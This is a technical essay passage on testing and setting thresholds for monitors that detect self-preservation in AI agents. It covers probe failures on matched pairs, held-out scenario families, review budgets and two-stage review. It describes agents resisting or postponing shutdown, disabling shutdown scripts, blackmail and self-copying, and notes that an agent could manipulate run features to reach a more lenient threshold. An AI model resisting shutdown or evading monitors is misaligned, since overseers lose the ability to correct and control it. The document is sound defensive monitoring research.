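In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on five language models. On broad test data, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Schwarz then wrote a rubric for pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, and manually reviewed candidates generated by language models. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

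The same thresholds blocked few prompts from XSTest, a standard collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. An evaluator who used only XSTest would have concluded that the probes handled hard negatives well. Similarly, a run that merely mentions a shutdown is too easy a negative for testing a self-preservation monitor. A better negative is nearly identical to a run in which the agent resists. For example, an engineer finds a bug in the script that would stop an agent and tells the agent to disable the script.

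Schwarz also chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%, where guessing would give 50%. In the example at the start of this section, moving the threshold would have restored the intended FPR without affecting AUROC. Here, the scores for harmful and legitimate requests overlap, so there would be many errors at any threshold. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction between the two kinds of request for the three models on which Schwarz tried it.

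### Holding out whole families

A scenario family is a group of scenarios with the same basic plot, such as replacement by a newer model, a budget cut or scheduled maintenance. If versions of one plot appear in both the training and the test data, the results will show how well the monitor recognises that plot. The test should instead leave out one family at a time:

1. Set aside every run from one family, including its hard negatives and matched runs.
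2. Train the monitor, choose its settings and set the threshold on the remaining families.
3. Score the family that was set aside, without changing anything, and record FPR and TPR for each variant.
4. Repeat this for every family, and report all the results along with the worst.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to wording, training probes on plain text and four writing styles, including pirate speech and formal prose, and testing them on four others, including slang and sarcasm. For self-preservation, the evaluator should also apply the threshold set on ordinary traffic to each scenario family, because the operator will use that threshold.

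The worst result among the variants is partly bad luck. Suppose ten variants all have a true FPR of 0.1%, and the evaluator tests each on 3,000 independent harmless runs. Each variant will produce three false alarms on average, but more often than not at least one will produce six or more, giving a measured FPR of at least 0.2%. The evaluator should test a variant again on new runs before concluding that it is unusually bad.

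### UCIP

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) tested UCIP, the self-preservation detector from the previous section, on simple simulated agents that move around a 10-by-10 grid containing a goal and a shutdown trap. Some agents maximise their own survival, while others maximise a task reward and survive only because it helps them collect more. UCIP fits a small statistical model to the agents' movements and calculates an entropy from it, which should be higher for agents that seek survival for its own sake. The full detector also applies thresholds to three other measures and filters out repetitive behaviour.

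With 30 runs per class, entropy separated the two kinds of agent perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Altman then tested the detector on agents designed to confuse it. It wrongly flagged 40% of runs by agents with high-entropy behaviour and 40% to 75% of runs by agents that partly mimic survival-seeking ones. Altman had set 25% as the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and treats these failures as a reason not to deploy the detector.

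The entropy signal also failed to transfer to a second environment, a one-dimensional corridor. Survival-seeking agents had an average entropy 0.381 higher than reward-seeking agents on the grid, but 0.035 lower in the corridor. The corridor averages were 2.22 for survival-seeking agents and 2.26 for both reward-seeking and randomly moving agents, all above the grid's entropy threshold of 1.97. Judged by entropy alone, nearly every run in the corridor would count as self-preserving. The other three measures might have rejected some of these runs, but Altman doesn't report the full detector's false-positive rate in the corridor.

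These numbers can't be applied to language agents, which produce text and tool calls instead of positions on a grid. The classes also differ. Both kinds of simulated agent try to survive, so a label based on actions might count both as positive, while UCIP is meant to distinguish their motives. The results still show that a detector can separate two classes perfectly and make many errors on a third.

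### A prompt tag and a robot

An audit of a language-model probe is closer to self-preservation monitoring, although it covered only one probe, which a researcher had trained to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. A tag in the prompt marked the user as on the free tier, from which the model could infer that it was being observed. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but fell to 0.50 when the researcher deleted the tag. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The researcher concluded that the probe was detecting the tag and not any belief of the model's.

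That conclusion goes a little too far, because only the tag indicated whether the model was being monitored. Without it, even a perfect probe for the model's belief about monitoring should have fallen to chance. A better test would express the same fact in different words, or put the tag somewhere it has no such meaning. Self-preservation monitors can still have this problem. If every threatening scenario contains the same sentence about replacement, a probe can get an AUROC of 1.00 by detecting that sentence. Rewording the sentence in some variants would show whether the probe depends on it.

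Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to predict failures of a simulated robot arm controlled by an AI model. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing the steps shortly before a failure was 0.972 when part of the camera image was covered, but 0.689 when the image was shifted. They also set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with a normal image. The monitor still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode in those same episodes, without any change in conditions.

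In the study, a "clean" episode is one with a normal camera image, whether or not the robot succeeded. The robot failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes in the main test, so some of the warnings may have been justified. Most of the problem comes from the unit of counting discussed in the previous section, which matters just as much for language agents that work in many steps. The drop to 0.689 is weaker evidence about language agents, because they have no camera image to disturb.

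### Resistance of different kinds

So far, the variants have mostly tested whether harmless runs keep their scores, but resisting runs can vary just as much. In the blackmail scenario, the agent does something it has reason to conceal, whereas many of the agents tested by Biyani and colleagues openly refused or postponed the shutdown. On the second coding benchmark, they most often explained that the request looked suspicious (39% of cases), while on the developer sessions they most often gave priority to the task (26%). Without the verification tool, 77% of the agents that didn't comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

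A probe trained on concealed resistance might detect signs of concealment and miss an agent that considers its resistance justified. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested a similar idea on language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version of each model learned to give hostile replies to a certain kind of harmless question. Another learned to first justify the hostility as protecting the user. Probes for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96% to 100% of the time and the second 0% to 21%.

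The task is artificial, and the 21% comes from the layers where the contrast was greatest. In other layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the same probe flagged the second version at least 60% of the time. It also flagged the original, harmless model between 33% and 83% of the time, depending on the layer, so it would have been a poor monitor anyway. Whether the second version believes its justifications is a matter of interpretation. The experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically and get very different scores, which is reason enough to include justified resistance in a test.

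The evaluator should therefore sort resisting runs by kind and report the TPR for each. Concealed sabotage, open refusal and silently continuing after an order to stop would be reasonable starting categories. The evaluator will need to check some cases by hand. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

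Labels based on the agent's view of its own behaviour are less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It is easier to verify that an agent disabled a shutdown script than whether it thought doing so was justified, so sorting by what the agent did and wrote is safer.

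Adding the missing kinds to the training data may improve detection of those kinds but worsen it for others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one neglected type of jailbreak to a detector's reference data, its catch rate for that type on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other types from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the type it was meant to help. The evaluator therefore has to test every kind again after any such addition.

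### Comparing the remedies

If the scores shift but resisting runs still mostly score above harmless ones within each variant, the operator can adjust the threshold. Suppose that the three variants from the first example each make up a third of all runs and that resistance is equally common in each. The options then compare as follows:

| Threshold | Overall FPR | TPR, scores lower | TPR, original | TPR, scores higher | Average TPR |
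|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold for all | 0.64% | 4% | 22% | 59% | 28% |
| One threshold per variant | 0.10% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Strictest of the three for all | 0.03% | 0.3% | 4% | 22% | 9% |
| One threshold, reset on the mixture | 0.10% | 0.8% | 8% | 33% | 14% |

A separate threshold for each context gives the best catch rate at the intended FPR, but it requires the operator to know which context a run belongs to and to have enough harmless runs from each. An operator usually knows which deployment a run came from and which tools the agent had, but can't easily tell how artificial a scene looked to the model. An agent might be able to influence some features, such as the length of the run, and so move itself to a context with a more lenient threshold.

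Using the strictest threshold everywhere requires no knowledge of the context. It keeps the FPR within the limit only if no new kind of run scores higher than the worst variant tested. In the example, it also misses almost all resistance in the lowest-scoring variant.

Resetting one threshold on a sample of ordinary traffic gives a review team about the right number of alerts overall, as long as the future mix of runs resembles the sample. But the errors are uneven across variants. In the example, 97% of the false alarms come from the highest-scoring variant, and the monitor catches only 0.8% of resistance in the lowest-scoring one. If the highest-scoring variant grew from a third of traffic to two thirds, the number of false alarms would nearly double.

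Conformal methods set the threshold with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. In the simplest version, the operator collects 999 harmless runs and uses their highest score as the threshold. If a new harmless run is exchangeable with them, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. But exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it fails if the new run comes from a different mix of scenarios. Mahato and Ren note that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold under dependence over time or a changed distribution. For that reason, they call their own percentile threshold a calibration rule and not a safety guarantee.

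The conformal guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never flags resistance can satisfy it. With 10,000 harmless runs, the conformal threshold is nearly the same as the ordinary quantile, and most of the benefit comes from choosing the right runs to calibrate on. It is sensible to set the general threshold on ordinary traffic and a separate one for the few deployments where agents regularly encounter shutdowns.

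## Setting the threshold from a review budget

Before deploying a monitor, an operator usually knows how many runs its agents complete in a week and how many of those runs people have time to read. These two numbers determine the highest FPR at which people can still read every flagged run. An operator can also set the threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms, but this requires guessing the base rate and how much harm a missed case would do.

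### Dividing reviews by runs

If the agents complete N runs a week and reviewers can read B of them, the monitor should flag at most B runs. With π for the base rate, T for the TPR and F for the FPR, this means:

N × (πT + (1 − π)F) ≤ B

When resistance is rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so F can be at most about B / N.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, discuss the same problem for a workforce that can process a fixed number of cases. Because the limit is a number, not a percentage, the best classifier can change as the total number of cases grows. If the number of runs doubles and the reviewers stay the same, the FPR has to be halved, and a different monitor may do better at that lower rate.

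In the running example of a million runs a week, ten of them with resistance, 50 reviews allow an FPR of 0.005%. Under the normal model, the threshold is then 3.89 standard deviations above the average harmless score. All three monitors in this table have an AUROC of 0.95:

| Spread of resisting scores | TPR at 0.005% FPR | Real cases caught a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.6 |
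| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.0002 |

The narrow-spread monitor would catch about one case a century.

Published tests rarely use an FPR this low. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also treats the audit budget as a fixed limit, but sets it at an FPR of 10%. That works for comparing monitors on about 6,200 transcripts, but it would produce 100,000 false alarms in a million runs.

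The number of false alarms also varies from week to week. If the average is 50, the count will exceed 50 by chance in almost half of all weeks. To keep the count at or below 50 in 19 weeks out of 20, the operator should aim for an average of about 40.

A monitor with coarse scores may not be able to reach such a low FPR. Suppose a transcript reader scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to one harmless run in 1,000. A threshold of 10 flags a thousand harmless runs a week, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Reviewers could read a random 50 of the thousand, but they would miss about 95% of the real cases that also scored 10. Pramod and colleagues average several scores from the same monitor, which gives a finer scale.

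### Putting a price on a miss

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more likely a resisting run is to get that score than a harmless one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the monitor should flag a run when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds against resistance. These odds are high when resistance is rare, so the score has to be strong evidence of resistance unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

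Suppose a review costs $50 and a missed case costs $1 million. Both figures are only illustrative. The right-hand side is then 99,999 × 50 / 1,000,000, or about 5. For the equal-spread monitor, whose resisting runs score d = 2.33 on average, the likelihood ratio of a score x is:

likelihood ratio = exp(dx − d²/2)

This reaches 5 at a score of 1.86, which 3.2% of harmless runs exceed. The rule therefore asks for about 32,000 reviews a week, at a cost of $1.6 million, and catches 6.8 of the ten real cases. The result depends heavily on the price of a miss:

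| Cost of a miss | Required likelihood ratio | Reviews a week | Real cases caught a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 500 | 63 | 0.7 |
| $100,000 | 50 | 2,200 | 3.0 |
| $1 million | 5 | 32,000 | 6.8 |
| $10 million | 0.5 | 190,000 | 9.3 |

A review budget also implies a cost for a missed case. With 50 reviews a week, the threshold is 3.89, where the likelihood ratio is about 570. At that score there are about 176 harmless runs for every resisting one, so at $50 per review, catching one more case by lowering the threshold slightly would cost about $8,800. An operator who could afford more reviews but stops at 50 is acting as if a miss costs $8,800.

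This figure is inversely proportional to the base rate, so it would be about $880 at 1 in 10,000 and $88,000 at 1 in a million. It is useful in an argument about the budget, because anyone who accepts the assumed base rate and thinks a missed case would cost millions should want far more than 50 reviews or a much better monitor. It doesn't show what the operator believes, since the budget may only reflect how many reviewers the operator could hire.

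Provost and Fawcett recommend entering a range of costs and checking whether the same classifier remains the best. Here the best monitor changes with the cost of a miss. If a miss costs $10,000, the wide-spread monitor is much better than the other two. At $10 million, the narrow-spread monitor has the lowest total cost, because the operator would then review about a fifth of all runs.

Weights on error rates can obscure how many false alarms count as much as one missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes with a weight of 50 on the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 on the rate of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary requests far outnumber attacks, one false alarm can count for much less than one missed attack, despite the larger weight. If attacks were 1 in 100,000 requests, one missed attack would count as much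 as 10,000 false alarms.

The rule uses the likelihood ratio because a higher score is not always stronger evidence. Flagging the runs with the highest likelihood ratios gives the best TPR at any limit on the FPR. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* restates. For the narrow-spread monitor, the likelihood ratio peaks at 19, at a score of 2.45, and then falls. It is below 1 at a score of 3.89, so a run with that score is slightly less likely to contain resistance than a run picked at random. Reviewers who read 50 runs with scores near 2.45 would find a case about every two years instead of once a century.

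These numbers depend on the exact shape of the normal curves, so they aren't enough on their own to justify choosing a band of scores. Still, if staged resisting runs all get moderately high scores and the highest scores in ordinary use go to something other than resistance, reading the highest-scoring runs first may be the wrong policy.

### Keeping the FPR under a cap

The budget rule gives a cap on the FPR, but a threshold at the raw quantile of a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set each one's threshold at the lowest score that kept the measured FPR within 5%. The true FPR was within 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation didn't help.

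Their alternative is to choose a stricter threshold from the ranked scores (the order statistics) of harmless runs. If k of n independent harmless runs score above the threshold, the probability that the true FPR exceeds a cap α is at most:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

This is the chance of seeing k or fewer false alarms in n runs if the FPR were exactly α. The operator picks the largest k for which the sum is at most 5%, and can then be 95% confident that the FPR is within the cap. The method works for any monitor and any distribution of scores. The runs must be separate from those used to train the monitor, so Tong and colleagues use half of the harmless data for training and the other half to set the threshold.

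The strictest choice, k = 0, puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if the highest score can't guarantee the cap, no lower one can. The bound for zero observed cases therefore gives the smallest sample that works, which is 59 harmless runs for a cap of 5% and about 60,000 for a cap of 0.005%. The next table compares the two methods at the 0.005% cap. Its last two columns are for the order-statistic rule, and the TPR is the equal-spread monitor's at the average FPR.

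| Harmless runs | Above the raw quantile | Chance that the raw quantile breaks the cap | Above the order-statistic threshold | Average false alarms in a million | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3 | 65% | 0 | 17 | 3.4% |
| 200,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 25 | 4.2% |
| 1 million | 50 | 54% | 38 | 39 | 5.2% |

At an FPR of exactly 0.005%, the TPR would be 5.9%. Requiring 95% confidence loses over 40% of those catches with only 60,000 runs, and about 12% with a million. The conformal threshold from the previous section needs only about 20,000 runs for a cap of 0.005%, but it keeps the FPR within the cap only on average, and any particular threshold set that way has a 37% chance of producing an FPR above the cap.

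At a million runs a week, collecting 60,000 runs takes about ten hours, though a sample from many deployments and several weeks would be closer to independent. Reviewers still need to check the top scores first, because at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 60,000 runs contains resistance.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied the order-statistic rule to activation probes, including some that monitor agents. One test, with agents that operate a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few even for a 10% cap, so the procedure returned no threshold. In a test on high-stakes prompts, 69 harmless cases were enough for a 5% cap, but only if the threshold was the highest score among them. The best monitor then had an FPR of 0.7% on new data, far below the cap, and a TPR of 64%. It probably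 missed some cases because the sample was so small.

The rule failed in a third test, where the probe predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case. With 100 harmless cases, the rule gave 95% confidence that the FPR was below 8.9%. On new tasks the FPR was 18.7%, or 14 of 75 cases, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The new tasks must have differed from the ones used to set the threshold, and a larger sample of the old ones wouldn't have helped. The 5% threshold had no false alarms in the same test, but it caught only 2 of 38 positive cases.

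### A fixed threshold or the top scores each week

Instead of setting a threshold, an operator can have reviewers read the B highest-scoring runs each week. In an ordinary week, this is nearly the same as using the threshold from the budget rule. The table compares the two methods for the equal-spread monitor, with 50 reviews a week. If the fixed threshold flags more than 50 runs, reviewers read a random 50 of them.

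| Week | Runs | Resisting runs | Flags, fixed threshold | Cases found, fixed threshold | Cases found, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 million | 10 | 51 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quiet | 200,000 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Busy | 2 million | 20 | 101 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Many real cases | 1 million | 200 | 62 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Reading the top 50 works at least as well as using a fixed threshold in every row. Reviewers fill time they would otherwise have spare in a quiet week, and they read the highest-scoring runs first in a busy one. Much of the difference in busy weeks disappears if reviewers with a fixed threshold also read the flagged runs in order of score.

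A fixed threshold works better than a top-50 policy when unusually many runs resist. Suppose a faulty deployment produces 200 resisting runs that all score well above the threshold. The number of flags jumps to about 250, so the operator can see that more reviewers are needed. Under the top-50 policy, reviewers would still read only 50 runs. They would soon notice that most of those runs showed real resistance, but about 150 resisting runs would go unread unless someone changed the policy.

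The same can happen with harmless runs, and then it is harder to notice. If a new deployment of cluster-managing agents adds 1,000 high-scoring harmless runs a week, these could fill all 50 places and push out real cases from every other deployment. A fixed threshold would make the problem obvious by producing about 1,050 flags, but under the top-50 policy the review team's workload wouldn't change. Recording the score of the 50th run each week would reveal the problem, and limiting the places for each deployment would reduce it.

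Google's security staff have tested a top-scores policy on people. *Facade*, by Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), describes a system that looks for employees who misuse their access to company data. In a simulated attack with 15 volunteers, reviewers audited the highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they had audited in the previous week. With ten audits a day at a company with over 100,000 employees, they would have found three or four of the 15. This result, like the other numbers in this section, holds only if a reviewer always recognises an attacker.

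Skipping recently audited people usually helped, because the same people tend to rank high day after day. But under some simpler ways of combining scores, the system picked an attacker before the attack had begun, then skipped them for the following week. Reviewers of AI agents could also skip deployments they have just checked, but they would run the same risk. Facade doesn't work for AI agents, because it scores people based on their colleagues and meetings.

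Research on insider threats often reports results by review budget, which would suit self-preservation monitors too. *ADSAGE* (2020) measures the share of malicious users that analysts would find each day if they investigated the k most suspicious users, leaving out days with no malicious users. When using such results, it still matters what share of the data the budget covers. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports that its best system found 90% of malicious activity with a budget of 250 a day, but that budget covered 6.5% of the data, while 50 reviews of a million runs would cover only 0.005%.

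Another option is to let the threshold move in response to what reviewers find. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a method that limits the share of errors nobody reviews. Reviewers read everything on the suspicious side of the threshold and a random sample of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold, and errors from the random sample count for more because each one represents many that nobody saw. The method makes no assumptions about how the scores behave, but the gap between the achieved and intended share of unreviewed errors can be as large as:

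(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors so far

Here η is the size of the adjustments and γ is the share of other runs in the random sample. If reviewers used all 50 weekly reviews on the random sample, 1/γ would be 20,000. At ten real cases a week, bringing even that part of the bound down to 10 percentage points would take about 385 years. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and offer a version with a different error measure for that case.

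For later review, the most practical policy is probably to read the top scores every day and send an alert whenever the number of runs above a fixed threshold rises sharply. Reviewing daily instead of weekly also shortens the wait, since the week's top 50 runs aren't known until the week is over.

### Blocking an action

A monitor that blocks actions needs its own threshold because its costs differ from those of a monitor that flags actions for review. In the cost rule, the cost of a wrong block replaces the cost of a review, and the harm that a correct block prevents replaces the cost of a miss.

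Suppose a wrong block costs $500 and a correct one prevents $1 million of harm. The required likelihood ratio is then 50, and at that threshold the equal-spread monitor blocks about 2,200 harmless runs and three resisting runs each week. If a wrong block would instead ruin a job worth $50,000, the required ratio is 5,000. The monitor then blocks less than one harmless run a week, but it stops a resisting run only about once every 16 weeks.

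In the $500 example, the blocking threshold is 2.84, lower than the review threshold of 3.89 that 50 reviews allow. The system would interrupt 2,200 legitimate runs a week, and reviewers could check only 50 of them. The costs alone might justify this, but users would probably stop trusting the system. Unless a cheap second check can clear most of the wrong blocks, it makes more sense to block only at very high scores and send runs with lower scores to reviewers.

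The value of blocking an action instead of reviewing it later depends on whether people can undo it. If an agent postpones its own shutdown by an hour, a reviewer who finds out the next day has lost little. If it copies itself to an outside server, the review may come too late to prevent anything.

Pramod and colleagues measure this by marking a harm window in each transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late. The median window was ten messages long for harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, and two messages long for malicious instructions hidden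 in a tool's output.

The best monitors in their study had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on these two kinds of attack, but all monitors were poor at raising the first flag within the window on the split-up tasks. The TPR for blocking should therefore count only flags that arrive in time. In self-preservation tests, the evaluator could start the window when the agent first acts against the shutdown and end it when the shutdown can no longer work.

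A threshold set on complete runs may also be wrong for blocking, because the monitor scores an unfinished run at every step and the false alarms add up. Gao adds that stopping a run at the first alarm prevents later attempts that the test would have counted. A blocked agent might also try again in another way. The operator should therefore set the blocking threshold on runs in which the monitor intervenes. The order-statistic rule matters more for blocking, since an FPR above the cap directly affects users, whereas reviewers can leave extra flags unread.

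### Three budgets and three base rates

The table shows what to expect from the equal-spread monitor when reviewers read the highest-scoring runs out of a million each week.

| Reviews a week | Base rate | Resisting runs a week | TPR | Caught a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6% | 5.6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 6% | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 6% | 0.06 | 0.12% |
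| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 17 | 3.3% |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 17% | 1.7 | 0.33% |
| 500 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 17% | 0.17 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.008% |

Reviewing a hundred times as many runs catches only about seven times as many real cases, because each extra review goes to a run with a lower score. A better monitor can help more than a larger review team. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the wide-spread monitor catches about 4.5 cases a week with 50 reviews, more than the equal-spread monitor catches with 5,000.

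## Adding a second review stage and re-checking the threshold in use

With 50 reviews a week, people who review the equal-spread monitor's flags directly find 0.6 of the ten real cases in a million runs. They can find more if the operator lowers the probe's threshold and has a language model filter the flagged runs before people review them. How much this helps depends on whether the harmless runs that set off the probe also mislead the language model. The error rates of both stages can also change after deployment, and some of those changes are hard to notice when real cases are this rare.

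### Two stages in a week of a million runs

At an FPR of 1%, the probe flags about 10,000 harmless runs and 5 of the 10 real cases. Suppose the transcript reader passes on 90% of the flagged real cases and 0.5% of the flagged harmless runs. People then get 4.5 real cases and 50 false alarms a week. Precision is about 8%, compared with 1.2% when they read the probe's top 50.

After the probe flags a case, the odds of resistance are about 1 to 2,000. If the reader confirms the flag, the odds rise by another factor of 180 (90% divided by 0.5%), to about 1 to 11.

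The reader can't recover a case the probe missed, so the probe's threshold limits what the whole system can catch. This table shows how many false alarms reach people at three possible thresholds if the reader passes on 0.5% or 5% of the harmless runs it receives.

| Probe's FPR | Runs for the reader | Real cases reaching people | False alarms at 0.5% | False alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 7.7 | 500 | 5,000 |
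| 1% | 10,000 | 4.5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.0 | 5 | 50 |

Without a probe, the reader would have to read all one million runs, and would flag nine real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The probe therefore reduces both false alarms and computation.

A second stage also makes weaker probes usable. The narrow-spread monitor catches about one case a century when it fills the 50 places alone. With a second stage, it can run at an FPR of 1%, where it catches 1.6 cases a week, and the reader would pass on about 1.5 of them.

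The reader's assumed rates are optimistic. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model in McKenzie and colleagues' tests caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. A reader with those rates would flag 2.8 real cases and 100 false alarms.

### When the same runs mislead both stages

The false-positive rate of the whole system is:

system FPR = probe's FPR × share of the probe's false alarms that the reader passes on

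The share of the probe's false alarms that the reader passes on equals the reader's ordinary FPR only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that in 450 of the week's runs an engineer asks an agent to disable a faulty shutdown script, and both stages mistake all 450 for resistance. If the reader also passes on 0.5% of the probe's other false alarms, people receive about 500 false alarms instead of the 50 they would receive if the mistakes were unrelated.

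Testing the reader on randomly chosen harmless runs would hardly show the problem. The 450 runs are fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the total, so they would raise the reader's measured FPR only from 0.5% to 0.55%. The evaluator has to test the reader on harmless runs that the probe has flagged.

If people can still read only 50 runs, and pick them at random from the 500, they find 0.45 real cases a week, fewer than with the probe alone. Raising the probe's threshold to an FPR of 0.1% might bring the false alarms back to 50 and the real cases to 2.0, as in the last row of the table, but only if the misleading runs have the same spread of probe scores as the other false alarms. If they all score near the top, most will still exceed the higher threshold, and the operator would have to improve the reader, for example by showing it who authorised the change to the script.

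Shared misses do less harm in this design. Suppose the reader recognises only six of the ten real cases, but most of the four it misses are subtle ones that the probe also misses. The reader could still pass on 90% of the real cases that the probe flags, compared with 60% if the misses were unrelated.

The operator can measure the shared false alarms in normal use because people read everything the reader passes on. A count of 50 false alarms in a week gives a 95% interval of 37 to 66 for the long-run weekly average, which rules out 500. Checking the 90% figure is harder because it requires runs in which the model resists.

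### Google's probes for Gemini

The best-documented pairing of a probe with a reader screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues built the probes for prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A positive is a harmful request from a person, so the results are not direct evidence about agents that resist shutdown.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold using a set of prompts that included no long ones and no ordinary prompts about coding. In the test, the ordinary prompts were all about coding, and the long ones had whole code repositories attached and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results therefore reflect both how well each threshold transfers to different prompts and how well each probe ranks prompts.

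| Classifier | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Maximum-pooling probe with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
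| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The plain mean missed nearly every long attack, presumably because of dilution. The maximum caught them all but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

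Kramár and colleagues say the ordinary attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs. In these results, it raised no false alarms but missed attacks.

All the probes in the table had an FPR close to 1% or lower on short prompts, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the 82% rate. A self-preservation monitor whose threshold was set on short agent runs could likewise have a much higher FPR on long ones. The long-prompt figures are also fairly uncertain. The selected probe's 1.2% is ten false alarms in 812 prompts, so its true rate could be from about 0.6% to 2.3%.

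Kramár and colleagues paired the probe with a prompted Gemini model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and the Gemini model classifies the rest. They measured error with the same weighted sum of error rates they used to choose thresholds. The selected probe alone had an error of 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone 2.0%, while sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. In a separate comparison, a pairing had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

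A self-preservation monitor shouldn't use the upper threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly 99% of the equal-spread monitor's 50 highest-scoring runs are false alarms, so every flagged run should go to the reader.

The results also give some reason to expect the two stages to share errors. Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14% of short hard negatives, while the selected probe flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. These rates don't show whether the two flagged the same prompts. But a probe's false alarms will contain a larger share of hard negatives than the traffic does, so the reader will probably flag well over 0.3% of them. At 14%, the reader in the running example would forward 1,400 false alarms a week.

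### Review volumes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company monitored its own staff's AI use. A language model checked coding sessions for misaligned actions and produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

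Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the next setup, in which people review roughly 50 trajectories a week. For one of the two monitors, the second stage removes 95% of first-stage positives, and a researcher receives about 30 summaries a week from a summarising step. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later report of that name, also gives a figure of about 50 trajectories a week. The 10,000 positives and the 50 trajectories come from different systems, so dividing one by the other would not give a real pass rate.

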